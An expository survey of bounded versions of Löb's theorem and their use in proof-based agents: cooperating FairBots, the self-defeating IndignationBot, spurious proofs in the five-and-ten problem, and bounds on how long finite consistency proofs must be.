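A blind search would still fall far short of a threshold of 2 × 10^8, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries strings. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They conjecture that two FairBots using the search heuristics of existing proof assistants could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and leave building them as an open problem. They also expect a trade-off between search speed and how much the two programs can differ.

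### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it applied to real programs. His objection is about nonstandard models of PA, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent that reasons in PA cannot rule out that it is working in such a model.

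Stevens read the whole theorem, including the words "there is a number k̂", as a statement about the agent's model. On this reading k̂ could be nonstandard, meaning larger than any ordinary number. The theorem would then guarantee cooperation only between FairBots with budgets that large, and a real FairBot, which runs for an ordinary number of steps, might find no proof and defect.

This objection fails because Critch puts "there is a number k̂" outside the provability claim: there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k). Whether T proves a sentence is a fact about finite strings of symbols, and it doesn't depend on which model of T one has in mind. The sentence must also contain a numeral for k̂, and only ordinary numbers have numerals. Line 9 also gives a way to calculate k̂ from N, the length of an actual proof.

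The objection that the threshold k̂ might not be an ordinary number would have had some force if Critch had shown only that T ⊢ ∃k̂ ∀k > k̂, p(k), where "there is" falls inside the statement T proves. A consistent theory can prove that a number with some property exists when no ordinary number has it. For example, PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. A sound theory proves only what is true of the ordinary numbers, so if T is also assumed to be sound, even the weaker result would guarantee an ordinary threshold, although we might not be able to calculate it.

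In Critch's version of the theorem, cooperation doesn't require T to be sound. By quantifier distribution, once k is large enough, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. FairBot_k finds that proof and cooperates, whether or not everything else T proves is true. FairBot does need T to be sound to avoid being exploited, because otherwise it might find a proof that its opponent cooperates when the opponent defects.

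Nonstandard numbers do matter elsewhere in the proof. In lines 5, 6 and 9, T has to prove that the inequalities hold for every k above some point, but Critch's growth condition requires only that they be true. Levine calls the stronger requirement "internal domination".

The theorem is false without the condition that T can prove f keeps growing. Let p(k) be "no number below k codes a proof of a contradiction in T". Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true, and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, p(k) is always true, so f(k) is always k and grows fast enough. T can prove □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, because if p(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has zero symbols. The theorem would then give T ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k). T would therefore prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem's proof fails for this f at line 6, because T cannot prove that f keeps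 growing.

FairBot's own f is k, so this difficulty does not arise for it, but T must still be able to prove a suitable bound on E. Levine asks for someone to establish internal domination for a specific system and coding, then use a repaired version of the cooperation argument to find the threshold.

### Later versions

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019, *Journal of Symbolic Logic*) contains the theorem and the result on unequal programs. In this version, E can be any increasing computable function.

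Critch and colleagues rename the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which later became DupocBot. They assume that the proof system can express every computable function, write a number k in about lg k symbols, and use abbreviations. They also assume that E is linear, because a computer can check realistic formal proofs in linear time. The growth condition then involves only lg k, and they define it as f(k) > c lg k for some positive constant c. The proof requires the inequality for every c, so this definition is too weak. For example, f(k) = (lg k)/2 would satisfy it. The mistake doesn't affect their results about particular programs, which use f(k) = k or k/2.

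They also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty about what the opponent will do. Their probabilistic version cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. A proof that both copies cooperate with at least this probability would make them do so, so the parametric theorem applies again. For large k and q of at least 0.5, the probability that both copies cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.99, these are 98% and 98.01%.

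Duclaux and colleagues formalise the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They use a specific theory, PA with two added constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", so they can prove what the earlier papers assumed. The theory can express every computable function because it contains PA. Its numerals are binary, and the proof does not need abbreviations. Instead of the linear bound on E, they prove a polynomial bound of degree 16, which is enough for the theorem. Proving this bound takes about 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

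The weaker bound is sufficient because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are much shorter than k. We can let g(k) be a power of lg k. Its 16th power is also a power of lg k, so k eventually outgrows it.

Their conclusion is also more explicit than Critch's. There is a natural number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. They state this in ordinary mathematics, outside the theory in which the programs search for proofs, so k₂ can't be nonstandard. But like Critch, they show only that k₂ exists.

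The polynomial bound greatly changes the illustration. Line 9 still requires g(k) to be more than 2 × 10^6. If E(a) = a^16, lines 5 and 6 then require k to be greater than (2 × 10^6)^16, which is about 7 × 10^100. A FairBot with a budget of 10^100 would be just below the guaranteed range. It might cooperate anyway, because degree 16 is only an upper bound and proof checking may well scale linearly.

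## A program misled by proofs about its own choice

Löb's theorem supplies a proof that leads two FairBots to cooperate, which is a good outcome for both. For a similar program, IndignationBot, such a proof leads to a bad outcome. IndignationBot searches for a proof of the sentence "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects", defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It is meant to cooperate with every opponent except those that would defect if it cooperated.

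IndignationBot defects even against CooperateBot, which should be its easiest opponent. CooperateBot cooperates whatever anyone else does, so IndignationBot's cooperation could not make it defect, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that it would.

### Why IndignationBot defects against everyone

The sentence in IndignationBot's code is a material conditional, the "if ... then" of mathematical logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So "If IndignationBot cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true if CooperateBot defects, but also if IndignationBot doesn't cooperate.

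Let p be the sentence "IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot", and suppose that PA proves p. A step or two later, PA also proves "if IndignationBot cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because it has already proved that the condition is false. IndignationBot finds this proof and defects, so p is true. PA can follow this reasoning from the source code, which gives

PA ⊢ □p → p.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves p. The proof that IndignationBot searches for therefore exists, and it defects.

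*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* first tries to prove the opposite by contradiction. But the assumption that IndignationBot defects leads to no contradiction, and cooperation looks equally consistent at first. Löb's theorem shows that IndignationBot, like two FairBots playing each other, takes the action that requires a proof. For IndignationBot, that action is defection.

The argument does not depend on the opponent being CooperateBot, so IndignationBot defects against every opponent, as DefectBot does. Critch accepts that the code fails to capture indignation. He finds it more interesting that such a simple program can look as if it obviously cooperates when it actually defects.

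### The same program with a proof budget

IndignationBot_k searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reports that the program still defects against everyone when k is large, and the parametric bounded Löb theorem shows why.

Let p(k) be "IndignationBot_k defects against CooperateBot", and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Extending it to a proof of "if IndignationBot_k cooperates, CooperateBot defects" takes a fixed number of extra symbols plus a fixed multiple of lg k, for writing the numeral k again. For large k, the longer proof still has fewer than k symbols, so the program finds it and defects. T can verify this for all large k at once:

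T ⊢ □_{k/2} p(k) → p(k).

Since k/2 outgrows every multiple of lg k, the bounded theorem applies, and IndignationBot_k defects for every k above some threshold. The margin between k/2 and k leaves room for the last few steps of the proof. FairBot_k didn't need this margin because it searches for the same sentence that Löb's theorem proves.

A small budget can help here. IndignationBot_10 cooperates with everyone, since no relevant proof fits into ten symbols. With a somewhat larger budget, it can find the short proof that DefectBot defects, and from this prove that DefectBot defects if IndignationBot cooperates. It then defects against DefectBot for the intended reason. The proof that makes it defect against CooperateBot has to use Löb's argument and is probably much longer. If so, the program behaves as its designer intended over a range of budgets, and more computing power makes it worse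 by letting it find this longer proof.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent with no opponent can go wrong in the same way. The standard example comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. UDT evaluates a policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm always follows it, rather than by tracing the physical effects of a single act. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as Cousin it, turned this into a model based on proofs. The agent A is a program inside a larger program U, the "universe", and has the source code of both. For each available action, A searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A does this, U returns utility u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

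In the five-and-ten problem, U pays 5 dollars if A takes 5 and 10 dollars if A takes 10. Both facts have short proofs from U's code. But suppose A stops at the first proof it finds for each action, and the first it finds for taking 10 is a proof of "if A takes 10, U pays 0". A compares 5 with 0 and takes 5. Because A doesn't take 10, the conditional is true. The proof is valid, and A has relied on no false statement. LessWrong users call this a spurious proof, meaning one whose conditional is true only because its condition is false.

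*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the mistake from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that A takes 5. Then PA proves that A doesn't take 10, and so proves that U pays 0 if A takes 10. If A finds this proof first, it takes 5. PA therefore proves that if it is provable that A takes 5, then A takes 5, so by Löb's theorem A does take 5.

The argument requires that PA can prove A will find a proof of "U pays 0" before a proof of "U pays 10", not merely that both proofs exist. Without this requirement, the same argument would also prove that A takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

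To study the effect of the order alone, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which PA proves the conditional. That is always either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves a wrong payoff as well as the true one, it proves that A doesn't take the action, and then it proves every payoff, including the first on the list. Benson-Tilsen's theorem works out the agent's choice from these first entries and the true payoffs. For the five-and-ten problem it gives:

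| First payoff tried for taking 5 | First payoff tried for taking 10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | whichever action its tie-breaking rule favours |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second row is strange because the true payoffs are not tied. Suppose the agent breaks ties by taking 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take 5, the agent would record 0 for taking 5 and either 0 or 10 for taking 10, so it would take 10 either way. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent doesn't take 5. The agent makes the right choice, but if it broke ties by taking 5, the same reasoning would make it take 5.

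### Limits and search order

The same problem arises without an oracle. Consider an agent that first searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one that taking 10 pays 0. If it finds none, it searches within the same limit for a proof that taking 10 pays 10. It also searches for a proof that taking 5 pays 5. Let p(k) be "the agent with limit k doesn't take 10". If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then for large k there is a proof of at most k symbols that taking 10 pays 0. The agent then records 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, so it doesn't take 10. The bounded Löb theorem again shows that p(k) is true for all large k. This agent always halts, and with enough computing power it takes 5.

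An equally limited agent avoids the mistake if it finishes its search before comparing payoffs. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, posted by cousin_it in 2010, describes an agent that collects every proof up to a fixed length and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. Suppose the limit is large enough to include the proof that taking 10 pays 10. The agent could then take 5 only if it had also found a proof that taking 5 pays at least 10. But it would receive only 5, so the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound theory. Spurious proofs about the action it doesn't take do no harm, because even if the agent finds a proof that taking 10 pays 0, it still has the proof that taking 10 pays 10.

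The agent does need a suitable limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from 2011, objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the universe's code alone. Without the limit, the agent needs some other rule for when to stop, and it may stop at a spurious proof. The finite agents came first in this line of work, and their inventors added the oracle to get rid of the arbitrary limit.

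The source of the proofs matters too, even if every proof is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Cousin it, 2012) considers an agent, A, that accepts a proof from another program, Q, checks it, and takes whatever action it shows to be best. Q searches for a proof of one sentence, X: "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A doesn't take 5, U pays at most 5". If X has a proof, Q finds it and A takes 5. The first half of X is then true by U's code, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So PA proves that if X is provable, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. A therefore acts on a valid proof and gets 5 dollars less than it could have.

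Q is dangerous because it ignores the ordinary proof that taking 10 is better. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, called this "motivated skepticism" in the comments. A searcher might also go wrong without being designed to. Suppose U performs a long calculation before paying the 10 dollars. The ordinary proof that 10 is best has to cover the calculation and becomes longer, while the spurious proof for 5 can leave it out and stays about the same length. A searcher that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious one first. The discussion left open whether some universe could mislead an agent that simply takes the first such proof in order of length. One commenter offered several constructions, but Cousin it found gaps in the arguments for them.

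### The chicken rule

Nesov also proposed a repair. Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. LessWrong writers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

With an oracle, the chicken rule removes all spurious proofs. Suppose PA proved that taking 10 yields 0. PA also proves from U's code that taking 10 yields 10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take 10. The rule would then make the agent take 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it proves only the true payoff for each action. The rule also blocks Löb's argument, since a proof that the agent doesn't take 10 makes the agent take 10.

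The chicken rule gives a finite agent a weaker guarantee. A finite agent always halts, so PA can trace its run, and if the agent takes 10, PA proves that it doesn't take 5. The rule can only ensure that no such proof is short enough for the agent to find. If a spurious proof has s symbols and the ordinary proof about the same action has n, together they give a proof of about s + n symbols that the agent doesn't take the action. The chicken search therefore has to cover proofs of at least that length to be sure of catching every spurious proof.

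For the agent above, which checks payoff proofs of up to k symbols, a chicken search of up to 3k symbols is enough to rule out spurious proofs once k is large. If there were a spurious proof that taking 10 pays 0, it and the ordinary proof that taking 10 pays 10 would each have at most k symbols. Together they would prove that the agent doesn't take 10, and the chicken search would find this combined proof and make the agent take 10. PA could then also prove that the agent takes 10, by tracing the run, and so would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is no such spurious proof, and the agent takes 10 because of the ordinary one. Consistency is enough here because PA can check what a halting program does, whereas the oracle version needs the stronger assumption that PA is sound.

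*A model of UDT without proof limits*, a LessWrong post from 2012, avoids having to choose k. Its agent searches until it finds at least one payoff proof for each action. It then applies the chicken rule to all proofs shorter than 10^L, where L is the length of the longest payoff proof it found. A proof contains its conclusion, which is about U, so L is probably greater than the length of U's code. In simple problems, 10^L symbols is then far more than the ordinary proofs require. The rule can still fail if an ordinary proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one, though the post has no example of this.

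Commenters asked why the limit had to grow so fast, and the poster agreed that L + 1 should work in practice. If a spurious proof works by first proving that the agent won't take the action, it contains a shorter proof of that claim, which a search up to L symbols will find. The larger limit also covers spurious proofs that reach their conclusion in some other way, and it makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

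Two FairBots can finish quickly if they happen to try the right proof first, but an agent with the chicken rule may act normally only after its search has failed, so it has to check every candidate proof. If L is 100, the larger limit is 10^100 symbols per proof, and even the smaller limit of 101 symbols leaves far too many strings for any computer to check.

Benson-Tilsen has other reservations. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the rule's natural counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this might only give those actions infinitesimal probabilities.

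For the oracle agents in Benson-Tilsen's model, however, nothing else works in general. To choose the best action in every universe, the agent must start by trying, for each action, a payoff at least as high as any possible payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because any action that PA rules out then looks as good as possible. If the first payoff tried for some action is lower, there is a universe in which that action is best but the agent never takes it.

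### Infinity, Löb's theorem and the meaning of "if"

Benson-Tilsen takes this result as slight evidence that such self-sabotage is unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and hopes that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would help. If so, unlimited reasoning would be partly responsible for the failure. But limiting proof length doesn't help by itself, since IndignationBot_k and the limited agent that tries 0 first both fail when k is large. Unlimited reasoning also doesn't always lead to failure, because the oracle agent that tries high payoffs first takes the 10 dollars.

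Löb's theorem matters here because its argument gives a spurious proof short enough for the agent to find before it chooses. Even without the theorem, PA would have spurious proofs about any agent that halts. A proof can trace the agent's run, establish that the agent takes 5, and then derive anything from the assumption that it takes 10. But such a proof has to describe the agent's whole search, so it is too long for the search to reach.

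A similar failure can happen without proofs or Löb's theorem. A commenter on the 2010 post imagined a universe where an agent gets 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and relies on probabilities for conditionals. Suppose it gives 99% probability to both "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true, so checking its probabilities against the truth would reveal no error. Like IndignationBot and the agent that takes 5 dollars, this agent treats a conditional with a false condition as information about what would have happened. I think this is the main fault, and Löb's theorem makes it much easier to run into.

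An agent that chooses 5 needs to know what it would get if it took 10, although its code makes taking 10 logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such conditionals counterpossibles and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs them.

One way to evaluate a counterfactual is to replace the agent in U's code with a program that simply takes 10, and see what U pays. This works for the five-and-ten problem, and the same substitution would show IndignationBot that CooperateBot cooperates whatever IndignationBot does. But U's code doesn't mark which part is the agent. If it also contains a differently written program that always makes the same choice, the substitution may replace only one of them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against such a program, the agent would then treat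 the other's choice as fixed and defect. Material conditionals avoid this, because an agent that can prove the two programs equivalent can also prove that if it cooperates, the other does too.

Another suggestion is to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Cousin_it objects that the answer depends on whether the agent's copies share the same random event. If they do, the problem's description in effect specifies where the agent's copies are. If they don't, the agent again treats their choices as independent of its own.

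A third idea is to trust whichever conditional has the shorter proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays 5 for action 2, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof that action 1 pays 10. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively pay 10. But PA has a short proof that it pays 0. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove both that the agent takes action 1 and that action 1 pays 10. Since action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, PA would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA would be inconsistent, so action 1 would pay 0.

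If the agent's search has a limit, PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by tracing the run and showing that the agent takes action 2. That proof has to be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The wrong conditional therefore has the shorter proof, and raising the limit only makes the proof of the right one longer.

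## A theory that proves its own consistency up to a given length

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove that no proof of a million symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence that the theory T has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. A consistent T can prove Con_T(n) for any particular n by checking every candidate proof. But no consistent T of the usual kind can prove the single sentence that Con_T(n) holds for every n.

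A proof that checks every string is extremely long, because there are 2^n binary strings of length n. For n = 10^6, this number has more than 300,000 digits. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked how long the shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) has to be, and whether some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵, bounds its length. If every proof were exponentially long, a limited reasoner could establish its own consistency only for trivially short proofs, and would be hardly better off than an unlimited one. Pudlák found in the 1980s that polynomial length is enough for a wide class of theories that includes PA, a result he reviews in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017).

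### A sentence with no short proof

Friedman had already shown that the proof can't be extremely short. It needs at least n^ε symbols, for some positive number ε that depends on T. The argument adapts Gödel's own. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ(n) for each n such that

T ⊢ δ(n) ↔ ¬□_n δ(n).

Logicians often paraphrase δ(n) as "I have no proof of length n or less".

Suppose that T is consistent and that δ(n) has a proof of at most n symbols. T can check this proof, so T proves □_n δ(n). But T also proves δ(n), which implies ¬□_n δ(n), so T is inconsistent, contradicting the assumption. Hence δ(n) has no proof of at most n symbols, which makes it true. T can still prove δ(n) by checking every string of at most n symbols, but that proof is longer than n symbols.

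The next step is to derive δ(n) from Con_T(m), where m is somewhat larger than n. We reason inside T and suppose □_n δ(n).

1. □_{E(n)} □_n δ(n), by bounded inner necessitation. E(n) is again the number of symbols that T needs to verify a proof of length n.
2. □_{n+O(lg n)} ¬□_n δ(n), from the supposed proof of δ(n) and the equivalence above.
3. □_m ⊥, from lines 1 and 2, with m = E(n) + n + O(lg n).

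So if T has no contradiction of length m or less, δ(n) is true. This reasoning is the same for every n, and writing it out for a particular n takes few symbols beyond the numerals. A proof of Con_T(m) with L symbols therefore gives a proof of δ(n) with slightly more than L symbols. Every proof of δ(n) has more than n symbols, so L can't be much smaller than n. If E(n) is about n^c, then so is m, and L is at least about m^(1/c). This is Friedman's bound, with ε a little below 1/c.

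The strength of the bound depends on the estimate of E. With the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their theory, ε would be about 1/16, and the bound for m = 10^6 would be less than three symbols. Pudlák later obtained a much better bound, of order n/log² n, for proof systems with Rosser's C-rule. This rule lets a proof go from "there is an x such that φ(x)" to φ(c), where c is a new name, and then use c without repeating φ. In the argument above, a bound of this order corresponds to an E(n) of about n lg² n. If E were linear, as Critch expects for real theorem provers, the lower bound would be proportional to n.

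For n = 10^6, which takes 20 binary digits to write, the sharper lower bound is 10^6/20², or about 2,500 symbols (roughly a page of text), ignoring constants. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cited this bound in reply to the mathematician Timothy Chow, who had asked about contradictions in PA with fewer than 2^1000 symbols. For that length, the bound is about 10^295 symbols, so nobody will ever write out PA's own proof that no such contradiction exists.

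A stronger theory can give a much shorter proof. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove Con_PA(2^1000) by substituting 2^1000 into the axiom. The proof takes about a thousand binary digits plus a fixed overhead.

The same observation turns Friedman's bound into a proof of Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T had an N-symbol proof that Con_T(n) holds for every n. By the quantifier distribution rule, each Con_T(n) would then have a proof of about 2N + lg n symbols. If N were 1,000, the proof for n = 10^6 would have about 2,020 symbols, fewer than the 2,500 it needs. For any N, the same conflict arises when n is large enough, because n^ε eventually exceeds 2N + lg n. Pudlák admits that this is a roundabout way to reach Gödel's theorem, but he used such estimates to show that one weak theory of arithmetic can't prove a restricted form of consistency for another that seems weaker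 still.

### Truth for short formulas only

The usual way to prove that a theory is consistent is to define truth for its sentences, show that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, and note that 0 = 1 is not true. T can't do this for itself, because no formula of T defines truth for all of T's sentences, as Alfred Tarski showed. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and T can define truth for those. Pudlák's upper bound uses these partial truth definitions.

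The definition has levels. Level 0 covers formulas that have no connectives or quantifiers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. Each higher level defines truth for more complex formulas in terms of the level below. For example, "not φ" is true if φ isn't, and "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(x) is true for every value of x. The definition has to handle the values of several variables at once, so T must be sequential, which roughly means that T can code any finite sequence of the objects it is about. With n levels, the definition covers every formula that could occur in the proof.

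The hard part is keeping all this short. If the definition of each level mentioned the level below twice, the length would double with each level and reach 2^n after n levels. So each definition must mention the level below only once. For example, instead of "A is true and B is true", we can write "every formula that is either A or B is true".

T then has to prove that its axioms are true by this definition. If T has finitely many axioms, it can do this one axiom at a time. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, but only those with at most n symbols can occur in a proof of length n or less, and PA can prove them all true at once by applying induction to the truth definition. Finally, T proves that the first line of any proof of length n or less is true, then that the first two lines are true, and so on, in at most n steps. Each step has length polynomial in n, so T's whole proof does too.

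These proofs also give bounded reflection for other sentences. For any sentence q, T can prove □_n q → q by showing that every sentence with a proof of length n or less is true, which avoids checking every candidate proof. Con_T(n) is the case where q is a contradiction.

The proofs for different n don't combine into one proof of consistency, because each n needs its own truth definition and these get longer without end. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, adds that, for finitely axiomatised sequential theories, a program can construct the proofs in polynomial time and a very weak theory can verify that the program works for every n. T itself can therefore prove

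∀n □Con_T(n),

which is the statement that T proves every finite instance. It still can't prove ∀n Con_T(n). To get from one to the other, T would need to know that what it proves about its consistency is true, and this is the kind of reflection that Löb's theorem rules out.

The known bounds on the shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) apply to different theories. S¹₂ in the table is Samuel Buss's weak theory of arithmetic, which is just strong enough to reason about polynomial-time computation.

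| Length of the shortest proof | Where the bound applies |
|---|---|
| at least n^ε | consistent theories that extend S¹₂, with axioms that a computer can recognise in polynomial time |
| at most a polynomial in n | finitely axiomatised sequential theories, and some theories with axiom schemas, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory |
| at least of order n/log² n | proof systems with the C-rule |
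| at most linear in n | finitely axiomatised sequential theories with the C-rule |

By the linear upper bound, a reasoner that can write proofs of at most k symbols, using a theory of the kind in the last row, can prove its theory consistent for proofs up to some fixed fraction of k. By the lower bound, it can't go beyond the length n for which n/lg² n equals k, which is roughly 900 million when k is a million and constants are ignored. So the reasoner can certify its own consistency over roughly the range of proofs that it could write down, give or take a logarithmic factor and unknown constants. These constants matter when a program has to prove that an equally limited search fails. Gödel showed that such a theory cannot prove its full consistency, but proving consistency up to a given length takes only a moderately long proof.

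The proof length isn't moderate for every formal system. Pudlák also surveys systems for propositional logic, which has connectives such as "and" and "not" but no quantifiers. Frege systems, the ordinary textbook kind, have polynomial-length proofs of their own reflection principle for each length of proof. Resolution, a much weaker system with a single rule, lacks such proofs even for a version of the principle that covers one tautology at a time.

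### The consistency of a stronger theory

Pudlák doesn't think the polynomial bound rules out a version of Gödel's theorem for finite proofs. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be useless to anyone who doubted the theory, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. He thinks the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories. He conjectures a finite counterpart: for every theory S, there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of S-proofs of Con_T(n). A stronger conjecture is that this holds for every consistent T that proves the consistency of S.

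If S is PA, the simplest candidate for T is PA+1. PA can prove that PA+1 has no contradiction of length n or less, but the only known proofs check every string up to that length, so they are exponentially long. An agent reasoning in PA could then feasibly certify its own theory up to a large n, but not the theory of a successor that uses PA+1.

Two reasons support the stronger conjecture, though neither is close to a proof. First, if every theory T had polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T+1, then PA would have them for PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and every later theory in the tower. Pudlák derives this from the fact that if R has short proofs about S, and S has short proofs about T, then R has short proofs about T. Second, even if PA had short proofs about PA+1, neither PA nor PA+1 could prove that a given method produces a correct one for every n. If PA+1 could, it would prove its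 own consistency.

Neither conjecture is likely to be proved soon, because both imply P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. In NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP, every "no" answer has one. "Does T have a contradiction of length n or less?" is in NP if we measure time against n, because the contradiction itself is the certificate. A "no" answer has no obvious certificate except the exhaustive check.

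If NP equalled coNP, "no" answers would have short certificates too. Pudlák shows how to use these certificates to build a single theory S. Its axioms are true sentences such as Con_T(n), each padded with symbols that encode its certificate without changing its meaning, so that a computer can recognise the axioms quickly. S would then have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T, and the conjecture would be false. The conjecture therefore implies NP ≠ coNP. It also implies P ≠ NP, because NP and coNP would be equal if P equalled NP. Nobody has shown the converse, so the conjecture might be false even if P ≠ NP.

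*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what such bounds would mean for a sceptic who cares only about contradictions short enough for someone to find. A proof of Con_PA(n) in a system she trusts might persuade her to stop looking. But if the conjectured bounds hold for that system, any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she could reasonably carry on searching.

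Kolář (2026), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*, restates the Friedman and Pudlák bounds and concludes, far more radically, that the definition of NP is "unsatisfiable". The argument doesn't support this. Kolář considers the set of sentences that have T-proofs shorter than some fixed power of their own length, and correctly points out that by Gödel's theorem this set leaves out many truths, but the definition of NP doesn't require the set to contain every truth. Kolář also claims that, by the Friedman–Pudlák theorem, no consistent system of the usual kind efficiently proves its own consistency statements, but the theorem includes a polynomial upper bound on the length of those proofs. No one has proved the related claim that certain propositional systems always need longer than polynomial proofs of these statements, which would imply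 NP ≠ coNP. The paper contains no new bound, and its computer-checked part covers known consequences of Gödel's theorems.

### Stronger theories that cost little

Some unprovable truths can be added to a theory S without S needing long proofs that the resulting theory is consistent up to a given length. Pudlák presents an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that shows this for any finitely axiomatised sequential theory S. For every consistent theory T that extends S, there is a true sentence φ that T can't prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs that S + φ has no contradiction of length n or less.

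Hrubeš uses the diagonal lemma to make φ equivalent to the statement that for every T-proof of φ of length ℓ, there is an S-proof of ¬φ of length at most 2^ℓ. Suppose that S has a proof of ¬φ with at most n symbols. S can check that none of the fewer than n strings shorter than about lg n is a T-proof of φ. Any T-proof of φ is therefore long enough that 2^ℓ is at least n, so the supposed proof of ¬φ falls within the limit, and φ is true. Writing out this reasoning gives an S-proof of φ of polynomial length. Together with the proof of ¬φ, this would give a contradiction in S, but S has a polynomial-length proof that it has no contradiction that short. So S can prove that ¬φ has no proof of n or fewer symbols, which is essentially Con_{S+φ}(n).

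Hrubeš designed his sentence for the purpose. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a more natural example for PA. Their example uses a hierarchy of fast-growing functions. F₀(n) is n + 1, and each later function applies the one before it n + 1 times, starting from n. F₁(n) is therefore 2n + 1, F₂(2) is 23, and F₃(2) has more than 121 million digits. The hierarchy continues past the finite stages to stages numbered by infinite ordinals. The first function that PA can't prove has a value for every input is F_ε₀, at the ordinal ε₀.

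Slow consistency is the statement that, for every x, if the computation of F_ε₀(x) halts, then the fragment IΣ_x of PA is consistent. IΣ_x has induction only for formulas with at most x alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first existential. The computation halts for every x, and a contradiction in PA could use only finitely many induction axioms, so slow consistency is true exactly when PA is consistent. PA can't prove this equivalence because it can't prove that the computation always halts. PA can't prove slow consistency either, but slow consistency is still strictly weaker than ordinary consistency, because PA with slow consistency as an extra axiom can't prove that PA is consistent.

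Freund and Pakhomov show that PA nevertheless has polynomial-length proofs that this extended theory has no contradiction of length n or less. They first prove, in a weak fragment of PA, that there is no such contradiction if F_ε₀(n) halts. They then give, for each n, a polynomial-length proof that F_ε₀(n) halts. No computer could finish this computation even for n = 2, but proving that it halts is much easier than running it. The first step fails if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency, so this method can't refute Pudlák's conjecture.

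We would like a general test for when a theory S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of an extension S + φ. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, proves that S has such proofs if it has polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency and S¹₂ can prove "if S is consistent, then so is S + φ". The paper's first version proposed that a similar condition, with a somewhat stronger theory in place of S¹₂, was both necessary and sufficient. Monroe has since used Hrubeš's construction to show that this proposed condition isn't necessary.

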